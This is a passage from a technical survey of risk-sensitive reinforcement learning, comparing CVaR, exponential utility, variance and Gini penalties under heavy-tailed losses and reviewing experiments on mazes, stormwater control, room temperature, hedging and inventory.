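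CVaR protects against errors in the model as long as no path is more than 1/α times as likely as assumed. The ERM has no such limit, but its guarantee weakens gradually as the error grows. If the relative entropy of the true model with respect to the assumed one is D, the true mean is at least the ERM minus D/β.

None of these guarantees covers an event that the designer left out of the model. In all three forms, the adversary can only reweight outcomes that have positive probability. If p is 0, then q is also 0, and the event adds nothing to the penalty, however large the loss.

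In a problem with many steps, ERM can penalize an adversary's changes one step at a time, because the relative entropy between two models of a whole path is the sum of the expected relative entropies at each step. CVaR and EVaR instead limit the adversary's changes over the whole path. Grand-Clément shows that nested CVaR and nested EVaR, which reset the limit at every step, are equivalent to planning with uncertain transition probabilities that an adversary chooses separately for each state and action.

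### Losses that follow a power law

With a single possible loss, every charge is finite. Real disasters come in many sizes, and for some of them the probability of exceeding a given size falls only as a power of that size. In the simplest case, the Pareto distribution, the loss X is always at least 1 and

$$\mathbb{P}(X > x) = x^{-a}, \qquad x \ge 1$$

The number a is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. The average of Xⁿ is infinite if a is n or less (Chen and Wang 2024, *Infinite-mean models in risk management*). The mean-variance charge is therefore finite only if a is above 2. The monotone version has the same limit, because it changes only the treatment of gains.

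For CVaR, the loss that the agent exceeds with probability u is u^(−1/a). Averaging it over the worst α gives

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha u^{-1/a}\,du = \frac{a}{a-1}\,\alpha^{-1/a}$$

The integral converges only if a is above 1, the condition for a finite mean. Lowering α raises the penalty but doesn't change this condition.

If losses follow a power law, the ERM penalty is infinite for every β above 0, because exp(βx) grows faster than any power of x. EVaR is the tightest of a family of bounds that use the ERM, so its penalty is also infinite. The VaR penalty is always finite.

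| Tail index | VaR charge at 5% | CVaR charge at 5% | Variance | ERM charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 0.75 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 7.4 | 22.1 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.1 | 15.2 | 168 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.9 | 27.9 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The ERM can be infinite for lighter tails too. Sadana and colleagues consider an insurer whose losses follow a gamma distribution, whose tail falls roughly exponentially. With shape 10 and scale 0.24, the mean loss is 2.4 and the ERM charge is

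$$-\frac{10}{\beta}\log(1 - 0.24\,\beta)$$

The penalty is 3.3 at β = 2 and 8.0 at β = 4, and it becomes infinite at β ≈ 4.17. For a power law, it is infinite at every positive β.

Many catastrophes appear to have very heavy tails. Chen and Wang collect published estimates of the tail index, including 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, about 0.7 for some wind damage, 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear power accidents and cyber losses, and below 1 for casualties in major earthquakes and pandemics. A loss with an index below 1 has an infinite mean, so even CVaR would be infinite for most of these catastrophes. Financial returns usually have lighter tails, with a finite mean but an infinite fourth or fifth moment.

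These estimates are uncertain, since any finite set of data has a finite average. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) describes an analysis of more than 40,000 operational losses at banks. The estimated index was below 1 in six of eight business lines, but significantly below 1 in only two. According to the paper, infinite-mean models fit such data better overall, although nobody can be sure that one of them generated the data.

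If every available policy has some chance of a loss with an infinite penalty, they all score minus infinity and the criterion can't rank them. An agent using it would have no reason to make the loss a thousand times less likely, even if it could do so without giving anything up.

The usual way out is to put an upper bound on the loss, since nobody can lose more than everything. Chen and Wang warn that such corrections can give varying or misleading results. We can check how much the bound matters by replacing every loss above it with the bound itself. For a tail index of 1.5, the charges are:

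| | Bound of 10,000 | Bound of 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean-variance, λ = 0.01 | 6.9 | 42.9 |
| ERM, β = 0.01 | about 8,620 | about 998,000 |
| CVaR at 5% | 21.7 | 22.1 |

The ERM charge depends mostly on the bound, which is the modeller's guess at the worst possible loss. The CVaR charge hardly changes with the bound, but only because the index is above 1. With an index of 0.7, the estimate for wind damage, the same change in the bound raises the CVaR charge from 888 to about 4,040.

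A cap on the probability of disaster is much less sensitive to the bound. With an index of 1.5, the chance of losing more than 5,000 is about 2.8 in a million under either bound. When an infinite mean can't be ruled out, Chen and Wang recommend statistical methods based on the ranking of the observations, such as quantiles, over those based on averages.

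## Learning each criterion from sampled episodes

All the scores so far assume that we know the probability of every outcome. An agent that learns from experience has only a finite batch of episodes, and a rare disaster may be missing from it. Policy A loses 1000 in one episode out of a thousand, so a batch of 1000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no disaster at all. Every return in such a batch is 0, and policy A looks perfectly safe under all three criteria. Otherwise the estimates depend on how many disasters happen to occur:

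| Disasters in 1000 episodes | Probability | Mean-variance, λ = 0.01 | ERM, β = 0.01 | CVaR at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | −11 | −314 | −20 |
| 2 | 18% | −22 | −381 | −40 |
| 3 | 6% | −33 | −421 | −60 |

The row with one disaster shows the true scores. The ERM estimate drops by more than 300 when the first disaster appears. Over many batches it averages about −220, which is above the true score and so makes the policy look better than it is. Sadana and colleagues set out to correct this bias. The CVaR estimates average −20, the true score, but a single batch can easily give 0 or −40.

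### Policy gradients

Policy gradient methods improve a policy by adjusting its parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. After each batch of episodes, the agent computes, for each episode, the direction of change in θ that would make the actions it took more likely. It multiplies each direction by a factor that depends on the episode's return, averages the results, and moves θ a small step along that average.

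For the mean, the factor is the return itself:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The other criteria change only the factor. Here μ is the mean and q is the α-quantile of the current policy's return. The last two columns give the factors for policy A with the same parameters as before.

| Criterion | Factor for an episode with return G | Policy A, disaster | Policy A, ordinary episode |
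| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | G | −1000 | 0 |
| Mean-variance | G − λ(G − μ)² | −10,980 | −0.01 |
| ERM | −exp(−βG) / (β E[exp(−βG)]) | −95,700 | −4.3 |
| CVaR | (G − q)/α if G ≤ q, otherwise 0 | −20,000 | 0 |

Adding the same constant to every factor doesn't change the expected direction, and a well-chosen constant, called a baseline, reduces the noise. But a baseline can't supply information about a disaster that didn't occur in the batch.

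### Two batches for the variance

The mean-variance factor contains μ, which the agent also has to estimate. Written out in full, the gradient is

$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\left(\nabla \mathbb{E}[G^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[G]\,\nabla \mathbb{E}[G]\right)$$

The estimate of the product at the end is biased if the agent estimates both E[G] and its gradient from the same n episodes. Multiplying the two estimates pairs each episode with itself as well as with the others, and these self-pairs add a bias proportional to 1/n. To remove the bias, the agent can estimate E[G] from one half of the batch and the gradient from the other half, which makes both estimates noisier. Luo and colleagues point out that sampling several complete episodes is enough for this "double sampling", although some papers claim that it requires a simulator that can produce two next states from the same state.

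Squared returns are a second source of noise. Suppose a policy almost always returns 40. The variance is close to zero, but G² is about 1600, so the two terms inside the brackets can both be large and cancel only on average. If the return is 400 instead, both terms are a hundred times larger. Shrinking the rewards makes the terms smaller, but it also changes the trade-off between mean and variance.

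Many methods instead train a second network, a "variance critic", to predict the variance of the return. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* argues that this doubles the number of networks and that errors in the second one can distort policy updates. One of its alternatives trains several tables of value estimates, each on a random half of the agent's experience, and penalises actions for which the estimates differ. This takes less computation, but the difference between the estimates is only a proxy for the variance of the return.

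### Per-step variance as a substitute

Another way to avoid the product is to penalise the variance of the individual rewards. With a discount factor γ, the variance of the return is at most the per-step variance divided by (1 − γ)², so a low per-step variance guarantees a low return variance. The reverse isn't true. On the safe route in Luo and colleagues' maze, the rewards vary even though the return is always the same.

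The penalty can also teach the agent to stay away from the goal. One popular method fixes a guess y for the average reward and trains an ordinary agent on the modified reward

$$\hat r = r - \lambda r^2 + 2\lambda\, y\, r$$

Early in training, the agent rarely reaches the goal, so nearly all its rewards are −1 and y is about −1. With λ = 0.1, an ordinary step then counts as −0.9. A goal reward of 20 counts as 20 − 40 − 4 = −24, and a goal reward of 40 counts as 40 − 160 − 8 = −128. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so wandering until time runs out totals −90 without discounting, which is better than the −128 for a goal reward of 40.

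Luo and colleagues tested the per-step method in 2023 alongside three methods that penalise the variance of the return. In their maze, a short route crosses a square whose reward is −15, −1 or 13 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Its mean reward is −1, the same as for any other square, so the only reason to take the slightly longer route is to avoid risk. With a goal reward of 20, both the per-step method and the double-sampling method, which used batches of 50 episodes, found the safe route. With a goal reward of 40, the per-step method failed and all three return-variance methods did worse, although the safe route still carried no risk.

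### Gini deviation

Their alternative, Gini deviation, is based on the gap between two independent returns, but it also equals an average of quantiles, each multiplied by 2u − 1, where u is the quantile's level. The objective therefore becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\mathrm{GD}[G] = \int_0^1 \bigl[\,1 - \lambda(2u-1)\,\bigr]\,\mathrm{VaR}_u(G)\,du$$

The agent estimates the gradient by sorting the returns in a batch and calculating each episode's factor from the gaps between them, without squaring anything.

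Luo and colleagues tested the Gini method on several other tasks, averaging over ten training runs. In a lunar landing game, landing safely gives a reward of 100, and landing on the right half of the ground adds normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 90 to the reward. Three of the four variance-based methods never learned to land reliably, and the fourth learned but later lost the ability. The Gini agent received about as much reward as a risk-neutral agent and landed on the left more often.

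In three tasks with simulated robots, entering a certain region added noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the reward. The Gini agent earned more reward than the return-variance agents and spent less time in the noisy region. The per-step method also learned to avoid the noise, because the noise comes from individual rewards, but this method failed in two variants where the noise fades as the robot moves forward. The Gini method's main drawback is that it needs a whole batch of episodes for every update.

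These experiments show that Gini deviation is easier to learn than variance, but they don't show that it protects against disasters, because their noise is frequent and symmetric, or very nearly so. The protection is probably weak, since the formula gives the worst outcomes a weight of at most 1 + λ. At λ = 1 the objective is the average of the worse of two independent episodes, which is about −2 for both policy A and policy B. A larger λ gives the best outcomes a negative weight, so the agent may again reject a policy that could only make it better off.

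### Exponential factors and long horizons

For the ERM, the agent weights each episode by exp(−βG). The normalising average in the table is the same for all episodes, so an error in it changes the length of the step but not its direction. The noise comes from the exponential weights. At β = 0.01, 1000 episodes of policy A have an effective sample size (the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) of about one equally weighted episode, compared with 50 for CVaR at 5%.

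The problem grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose an episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. One policy always returns H, while another returns 0 with probability exp(−βH) and H otherwise. For the second policy,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta G}\right] = \left(1 - e^{-\beta H}\right)e^{-\beta H} + e^{-\beta H} \approx 2\,e^{-\beta H}$$

so its ERM is lower by about log(2)/β. To notice the difference, the agent has to see a bad episode, which takes about exp(βH) attempts. At β = 0.1 the difference is 6.9 units whatever the horizon, but the number of attempts is about 22,000 for 100 steps and 485 million for 200.

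The earlier sample bounds for the recursive objective grow in the same way, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of H. A designer can reduce the number of samples needed by lowering β as the horizon grows, but the agent then becomes less averse to a loss of any given size.

Algorithms that learn values step by step face another difficulty, because the Bellman equation for the ERM takes the logarithm of an average over next states, and the agent observes only one next state at a time. The logarithm of a single sample is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the average. One algorithm by Thoppe and colleagues therefore keeps a separate running estimate of the average and updates it faster than the values. Their other algorithm learns the exponentials directly, without the logarithm, so a single observation is enough.

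### Stability and robustness with exponential criteria

Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, tested how well agents trained with exponential criteria perform when the environment changes. They used Cart-Pole, a task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They trained agents for 2000 episodes with a pole of length 0.5, tested them with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

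At the pole length used in training, a risk-averse agent with β = 0.1 did about as well as a risk-neutral one, both on average and in the worst 10% of episodes. But the risk-averse agent learned faster, and its worst episodes deteriorated less when the pole length changed. In a second version, which also learned a value function, the risk-neutral agent needed 5000 training episodes to match what the risk-sensitive agents achieved in 2000. Behaviour was stable across a range of small positive values of β.

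Noorani and colleagues also used Acrobot, where the agent swings up a double pendulum. A plain risk-neutral policy gradient never solved the task, while the exponential version did at least as well as a risk-neutral method with a baseline. They explain this by showing that the exponential already contains a baseline. In the version with a value function, risk aversion improved robustness only for small changes to the pendulum.

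Part of the benefit may not come from risk aversion, because *risk-seeking* agents also learned faster and were often somewhat more robust. In Cart-Pole, each step earns 1, so with γ = 0.99 the discounted future reward stays below 100. At β = 0.1, the factor is close to −10 for an action just before a fall and almost 0 for one followed by a long period of balancing. The agent therefore learns mainly from its failures, and the factors stay bounded. Neither task has rare, very large losses, for which the exponential would cause the most noise.

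The algorithm also departs from the exact gradient by using only the rewards that follow an action. It omits earlier rewards because they don't depend on the action, but they multiply the exponential rather than adding to it, so omitting them changes how much weight each state gets. This can change the direction of the update if the network shares parameters across states. The algorithm also restarts the discounting at every step with the same β, so it doesn't exactly optimise the ERM of the whole discounted return.

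### Blindness to success

The CVaR factor is zero for every episode above the quantile, so at α = 5% the agent learns from only the worst 50 of 1000 episodes. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues conclude that sample efficiency falls by a factor of 1/α compared with maximising the mean.

They also identify a more serious problem, which they call *blindness to success*. In their version of the maze, the agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. A guard watches the short route in 20% of episodes and takes a number of points drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 32. An agent on the short route loses 6.4 points to the guard on average, but about 76 on average in the worst 5% of cases, so an agent that maximises CVaR should take the long route. At the start of training, however,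 the worst 5% of episodes are those in which the agent meets the guard or never reaches the goal. If the agent happens to take the long route and reaches the goal, its return is above the 5% quantile, so it learns nothing from that episode.

Learning can stop when many episodes share the same bad return. Suppose α is 5% and a quarter of all episodes end with the lowest possible score, so the estimated quantile q equals that score. The lowest-scoring episodes contribute nothing to the gradient because G = q makes the factor (G − q)/α zero, and the others contribute nothing because they lie above q. The gradient is therefore zero, the policy doesn't change, and the next batch will probably look the same. In one of the maze experiments, as many as 90% of episodes had identical low returns.

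Greenberg and colleagues prove that this is hard to escape by luck. If a fraction f > α of episodes share the lowest return, the chance that any of the next n batches of N episodes produces a useful gradient is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(f-\alpha)^2}$$

With f = 25%, α = 5% and 400 episodes per batch, the probability of escape is below one in ten million even after a million batches. Larger batches make escape less likely because they estimate the quantile more accurately.

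The remedy has two parts. The agent begins by maximising the mean and gradually lowers α to the desired level, so that it can learn from good episodes first. A separate sampler learns which conditions are dangerous, such as the presence of a guard, and produces them more often. The gradient calculation corrects for the altered probabilities. In the ideal case where every sampled episode comes from the worst 5%, the variance of the gradient estimate falls to at most 5% of its former value.

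This combination learned faster than the standard CVaR gradient and achieved a higher mean and CVaR in the maze, a driving task and a server-allocation task. In the driving task, the risk-neutral agent had an accident and the standard CVaR agent stayed too far behind the car in front, while the new agent kept a safe distance. The sampler needs some control over the environment, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

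### Return capping

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep all the episodes and cut down the high returns instead. The agent maximises the ordinary mean of min(G, C), where C is a cap. This follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, since

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(G, C)] = C - \mathbb{E}[\max(C - G,\, 0)]$$

For a fixed cap C, maximising the mean capped return minimises the expected shortfall below C. Mead and colleagues prove that if C is the α-quantile of the return under the best CVaR policy, any policy that maximises the capped mean also maximises CVaR. The agent can spread the capped return over the steps, as in Muni and colleagues' planning method, and use a standard learning algorithm.

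The right cap is unknown at first, because it depends on the policy the agent is trying to find. After each batch, the algorithm moves the cap C part of the way towards the current policy's quantile. This alone could make the gradient vanish again, because if a quarter of episodes share the lowest return and C settles there, all capped returns are equal. To prevent this, the algorithm keeps C at or above a minimum.

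The CVaR of any known policy, such as doing nothing, is a safe minimum because it can't exceed the α-quantile of the best CVaR policy. Mead and colleagues set the minimum slightly higher so that the agent can tell success from doing nothing. The proof doesn't cover this choice, and setting the minimum too high makes the agent optimise the wrong objective.

One of their tests is a betting game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and can bet six times, with an 80% chance of winning each bet. Betting everything each time maximises the mean but ends in ruin 74% of the time. They report consistently better results than their baselines across several environments, but a later comparison was less favourable.

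### Quantile gradients

That comparison comes from Luo and Delage (2026), *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*. CVaR is the average of the quantiles below α, and quantiles, unlike CVaR, can be decomposed correctly over risk levels. Their agent therefore adds a gradient for that average to the usual CVaR gradient. Both optimize the same quantity, so the addition doesn't change the objective.

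For the second gradient, the agent learns a function v(s, u), the u-quantile of the future reward from state s. In state s at level u, the agent aims for a future reward of v(s, u), and the credit for an action is u minus the probability of falling short of this amount after taking it. When the next reward r arrives, the agent still needs v(s, u) − r, ignoring discounting. Its new level is the lowest one at which the next state's quantile reaches that amount. Every step of every episode helps to train v, and the agent now also learns from good episodes because their actions earn credit.

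Luo and Delage compared the methods on three tasks, with ten training runs each and only 20 episodes per update. As in the Gini experiments, a risky region adds normally distributed noise with mean zero.

| Task | α | CVaR gradient | Return capping | CVaR and quantile gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze, noise of standard deviation 30 | 10% | Fails to learn | High return, but not always the safe route | Quickly learns the safe route |
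| Lunar landing, noise of 100 on the right | 20% | Learns slowly | High return, but lands on the right too often | Almost always lands on the left |
| Balancing a pendulum, noise of 10 per step | 20% | Learns slowly, but avoids the noise | High return, but doesn't reliably avoid the noise | High return and avoids the noise |

With 20 episodes and α = 10%, the standard CVaR gradient uses only two of the episodes, which explains much of its difficulty. Return capping underperformed in the maze even though Luo and Delage gave it the correct cap. However, their implementation does not reuse episodes for several updates, as the original does.

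The paper doesn't prove that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting point. It suggests reducing that part's share to zero during training, which leaves the ordinary CVaR gradient with its usual guarantees. The agent sees only the current state, so its policy can't depend on the reward so far, as the best CVaR policy may need to. Because the noise is frequent and α is at least 10%, the results provide little evidence about disasters that occur once in a thousand episodes.

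### Extrapolating to rarer losses

For a tail of 0.1%, a batch of 1000 episodes contains a single relevant observation. Pérez Mendoza and Godin use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, to estimate the rest of the tail from less extreme losses. The agent picks a threshold u and looks at how far the larger losses exceed it. For a wide class of distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution if the threshold is high enough. It has a scale σ and a shape ξ, where a larger ξ means a heavier tail. If a fraction p of losses exceeds u, with p greater than α, the CVaR charge is

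$$u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1 + \frac{(p/\alpha)^{\xi} - 1}{\xi}\right]$$

Suppose 50 of 1000 losses exceed u = 100, the estimated scale is 10, and α is 0.1%. The estimated CVaR is about 274 if the shape ξ is 0.4 and about 187 if ξ is 0.2. The agent now uses 50 observations instead of one, but the result depends strongly on ξ, which is hard to estimate from that few.

An earlier method by Davar and colleagues optimised this objective by changing one policy parameter at a time, which is too slow for a neural network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin calculate all the derivatives at once, treating the threshold as fixed during each update. If no threshold passes a statistical test of fit, the agent uses the ordinary CVaR estimate instead.

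They tested the method on a trader who has sold a call option. The share costs 100, the option pays out if the price is above 140 after 63 trading days, and about once in ten years the price jumps by roughly half. Two identical networks learned to minimise the average of the worst 0.1% of losses, one with the ordinary estimate and one with extreme value theory. The researchers then measured hedging losses on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3000 paths from the 0.1% with the largest option payouts:

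| Hedging loss | Ordinary paths, standard CVaR | Ordinary paths, extreme value theory | Extreme paths, standard CVaR | Extreme paths, extreme value theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The advantage on extreme paths persisted as the number of training paths varied from 50,000 to 400,000. But in a separate comparison over four training runs, both methods ended with a similar CVaR at 0.1%, the quantity they were trained to minimise, and extreme value theory only reached it faster and more steadily. The extreme paths are those with the largest payouts, which aren't necessarily the ones on which the trader loses most, and Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading the result as an equal reduction in overall risk.

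This method of estimating the shape parameter ξ also requires ξ to be below 1/2, which means a tail index above 2. The tail index estimates for catastrophes mentioned earlier are all below 2.

Extrapolation also needs milder losses that come from the same process as the disaster. A flood defence that is nearly overtopped every few years provides them, but policy A doesn't. If a batch of policy A's episodes doesn't include the disaster, every loss in it is zero, and a curve fitted to zeros can't predict a loss of 1000. A sampler like that of Greenberg and colleagues could still find the loss if the designer can control the conditions that cause it and has included them among those the sampler varies.

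## Experiments that compare the criteria on the same task

Most of the experiments described so far test methods for optimising a single criterion, so they don't show how much the choice of criterion matters. In 2019, Chapman and colleagues optimised a stormwater system and a temperature-controlled room under both CVaR and exponential utility, and compared what the agents did. They didn't optimise a variance penalty, but treated exponential utility as an approximation to one.

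### Water tanks and room temperature

In the stormwater task, the agent adjusts a valve between two tanks every five minutes during a four-hour storm. The cost at each step is how far the water is above the limit in the worse tank, and the agent tries to keep the total cost low. In the other task, the agent tries to keep a room between 20 and 21 °C for an hour.

Chapman and colleagues compared the criteria at three levels of caution. They write the exponential parameter as θ, which equals −2β in the notation for returns.

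| Level of caution | CVaR level α | θ | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly risk-neutral | 99% | −0.01 | 0.005 |
| Typical | 5% | −0.95 | 0.475 |
| Nearly worst-case | 1% | −0.99 | 0.495 |

The experiment simulated each policy one million times, using the same random disturbances for all policies, so differences in their results don't come from different random draws.

In the stormwater task, the choice made little difference. Moving the CVaR agent from nearly risk-neutral to nearly worst-case lowered the average of the worst 1% of costs by about 0.02, the mean by 0.01 and the variance by 0.004. At the typical level, switching from exponential utility to CVaR produced similar reductions. Chapman and colleagues attribute the small effects to the agent's limited control, since water moves between the tanks only by gravity.

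Approximation error may explain part of these differences. The planner used a grid with water levels 0.1 feet apart. A nearly risk-neutral agent should already have almost the lowest possible mean, so greater caution shouldn't have lowered it further.

The simulated storm also contains very little risk. Runoff in each five-minute step is an independent draw with a mean of 12.16 cubic feet per second and a variance of 3.22. Over 48 steps, the draws add up to 584 on average, with a standard deviation of about 12, so total runoff typically varies by only 2%. In a real storm, heavy rain in one interval usually means heavy rain in the next, and the total can be far above average.

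Planning with CVaR for these tanks took about 230 hours on a four-core machine, using a grid of 50,490 combinations of water levels and risk level. The planner used the recursion over risk levels that Hau and colleagues later showed can fail. Chapman and colleagues had proved the recursion correct for a class of linear systems, but the tanks aren't linear. The simulated costs still show what the policies achieved, but a better CVaR policy may exist.

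The results for the room were clearer. When it started at 20.1 °C, the worst 1% of costs averaged substantially lower under the CVaR policies than under the exponential ones. Greater caution reduced the variance under exponential utility, but at the typical level the CVaR policy also had the lower variance.

The choice of criterion mattered much less when the room started at 20.5 °C, in the middle of the target range. Random disturbances tend to warm the room, and Chapman and colleagues argue that from this starting point the agent can do little to prevent high temperatures. They say the control can only heat, but in their equations it cools, since the room drifts towards 32 °C without power and towards 12.4 °C at full power. Whether the control heats or cools, a room that starts at 20.5 °C has less margin before it becomes too warm.

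They also tested the typical policies from 20.1 °C under a disturbance distribution different from the one used for planning, and CVaR kept its advantage. This is limited evidence of robustness because they tried only one alternative distribution.

Chapman and colleagues conclude that CVaR may be preferable if the distribution of total cost is lopsided, the designer wants to penalise the tail, and the agent has enough control to influence it. Otherwise they suggest exponential utility, which is easier to implement, faster to compute and requires milder assumptions.

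### Was the pairing fair?

In all three pairs, θ is α − 1. This doesn't make the levels comparable, because α is a fraction of cases, while θ depends on the units of cost. Measuring overflow in inches instead of feet would make the criterion twelve times as risk-averse at the same θ. From the typical to the nearly worst-case level, α falls by a factor of five while β rises by only 4%.

By the earlier formula for normal distributions, β = 0.475 matches CVaR at 5% if the standard deviation of the total cost is about 8.7. Total costs in the room can hardly vary that much, because there are only 13 temperature readings, and each has a cost between −0.5 in the middle of the target range and 2 at the edge of the temperature grid. With a smaller standard deviation, β = 0.475 is less cautious than CVaR at 5%.

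The experiment therefore shows that a CVaR agent can limit tail costs better than a *mildly* risk-averse exponential agent, but not how an exponential agent with a larger β would have done. A fairer test would vary both agents' risk parameters and compare policies with the same mean cost.

### The follow-up with stronger risk aversion

Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, tested a much wider range of β on a similar room. The mean and variance of the cost were so close at β = 0.000025 and β = 1.5 that the points overlap on their plot. All three β values from 2019 lie between these two, which supports the suspicion that the earlier exponential agents were close to risk-neutral.

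The new stormwater system has a pump that can move water in either direction, so the agent has more control. The cost is the volume of water that enters a combined sewer, which also carries untreated wastewater and can overflow into rivers. Smith and Chapman simulated ten million runs for each setting. For CVaR they used Bäuerle and Ott's method, which tracks the running total and avoids the flaw in the recursion over risk levels. However, this method needs a much larger grid:

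| | Exponential utility | CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Room: grid points | 51 | 51 × 67 |
| Room: computing time | 2 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Stormwater: grid points | 3,976 | 3,976 × 491 |
| Stormwater: computing time | 10 minutes | 136 hours |

One CVaR calculation covers every α, whereas exponential utility needs a new one for each β. But even if each calculation took ten minutes, exponential utility would need less than two hours for the ten β values tested on the stormwater system.

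Smith and Chapman examined whether raising β lowers the variance and raises the mean cost, as a variance penalty would. In the room, it did so for starting temperatures of 19.8 and 20 °C, up to the largest value shown, β = 30. For starting temperatures of 20.5 °C and above, the trade-off was negligible and ended at a β of about 1.25 to 1.5, beyond which the mean and the variance both rose.

The stormwater results also depended on the initial water levels. With levels of 2 and 5 feet, mean and variance increased together as β rose. With levels of 2 and 5.5 feet, mean and variance traded off for small β, but both increased between β = 0.5 and β = 1. Smith and Chapman found a consistent trade-off over a wide range of β only in the classical setting with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise.

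They conclude that designers must use exponential utility cautiously, because making β too large can worsen both the mean and the variance. This is a good reason not to substitute exponential utility for a variance penalty, but an agent that maximizes exponential utility may be right, by that criterion, to accept a worse mean and variance. Suppose one policy loses 10 in one episode out of a thousand and another loses 5 in half of all episodes. The second has a much higher average loss and variance. At β = 30, however, it is equivalent to a certain loss of about 5.0, and the first to a certain loss of about 9.8, so the agent chooses the second to avoid the loss of 10.

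Smith and Chapman evaluate the exponential policies by mean and variance, and the CVaR policies by the VaR and the average excess beyond it. We therefore can't tell from these results which criterion gave the better tail, or whether a large β protected against the worst outcomes in these tasks. We would need the tail averages of the exponential policies to answer either question.

For CVaR, lowering α consistently raised the VaR of the cost and reduced the average excess beyond it. Smith and Chapman find this useful for comparing designs, but point out that it isn't surprising. For any fixed distribution, lowering α raises the VaR and leaves less excess above it, even if the agent doesn't change its behaviour.

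They compare the criteria directly by calculating safe sets. A safe set contains the initial water levels from which the best achievable score stays within a limit. Near risk neutrality, exponential utility and CVaR give indistinguishable sets. At the strongest settings, β = 1 for exponential utility and α = 0.5% for CVaR, the exponential sets are noticeably larger, so CVaR is the stricter criterion there. The designer can't match it by raising β further, because the stormwater calculation becomes numerically unstable when β exceeds about 1.

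This instability depends partly on how the designer writes the costs. In the room, Smith and Chapman added a constant to make every cost non-negative. This doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes the exponentials larger, and the calculation became unstable beyond β = 4.

Smith and Chapman recommend CVaR for stormwater because regulations often refer to quantiles such as the 100-year storm, and because CVaR is expressed in physical units. But they say it takes too much computation for larger stormwater systems. They consider exponential utility better suited to heating and cooling, where extreme temperatures are inconvenient rather than dangerous, although they doubt how well it works there, given their own results for the room.

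However, they study risk-averse control of stormwater partly because large, infrequent overflows are thought to do disproportionate ecological harm. CVaR of the overflow volume doesn't reflect this, because doubling every volume in the tail only doubles the score. A designer who accepts the ecological argument would have to apply CVaR to an estimate of harm instead of volume, or use a criterion that penalises large losses more than proportionally.

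### Entropic policies in a shop

A designer who cares about CVaR or the probability of disaster may still find exponential utility useful for generating good policies with little computation. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* tests this on its inventory problem by choosing from the policies on the optimality front. A shop can hold ten items and starts with none. In each of ten periods it orders stock, and demand is a random number between 0 and 10 with a mean of 5. Each sale brings in 4, storage costs 1 per item, and an order costs 3 plus 2 per item.

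The researchers set thresholds at various fractions of the highest achievable mean return and calculated the probability of ending at or below each one. They also calculated the lowest probability that any policy can achieve, including policies that track past rewards.

| Threshold, as a share of the best mean | Risk-neutral, failures per million | Best entropic policy | Best possible | Entropic divided by best possible |
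| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 97,700 | 87,800 | 44,700 | 2.0 |
| 66% | 46,200 | 39,100 | 16,500 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 5,730 | 3,260 | 785 | 4.2 |
| 33% | 424 | 84 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 25% | 111 | 12.6 | 0.63 | 20 |

At the lowest threshold, the best entropic policy fails about a ninth as often as the risk-neutral one, but still 20 times as often as the best policy for that threshold. The gap widens as failure becomes rarer, which is a drawback for avoiding catastrophes. The best policy for a threshold depends on how much the shop has already earned. A shop safely past the threshold can protect its result by ordering less, while one that has fallen behind has to keep trading. An entropic policy orders the same amount in both cases if the stock and the period are the same.

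The differences in CVaR are smaller:

| Method | CVaR at 5% | CVaR at 10% | CVaR at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-neutral | 31.45 | 34.68 | 44.74 |
| Nested CVaR | 30.00 | 33.80 | 44.89 |
| Maximising EVaR | 32.28 | 35.46 | 45.03 |
| Best entropic policy | 32.54 | 35.56 | 45.03 |

At 5%, nested CVaR does worse than the risk-neutral policy. The best entropic policy improves on the risk-neutral policy by about 3.5%. The researchers don't give the highest possible CVaR, so we can't tell what share of the possible improvement this is.

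All the methods use the same model with known probabilities, which makes the comparison clean. But the shop faces only ordinary fluctuations in demand, and no single event can ruin it. Also, none of the methods uses a variance penalty.

A second task shows when ignoring past rewards does no harm. An agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, receives −0.5 if it falls, and earns more the sooner it reaches the goal. It receives nothing along the way, so it needs to know only its position and the time. The best entropic policy has a 4.65% chance of failing to reach the goal, the same as the best possible policy, compared with 4.84% for the risk-neutral policy. With very strong risk aversion, however, the agent stays away from the cliff and in some positions doesn't try to reach the goal.

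### Hedging under two preferences

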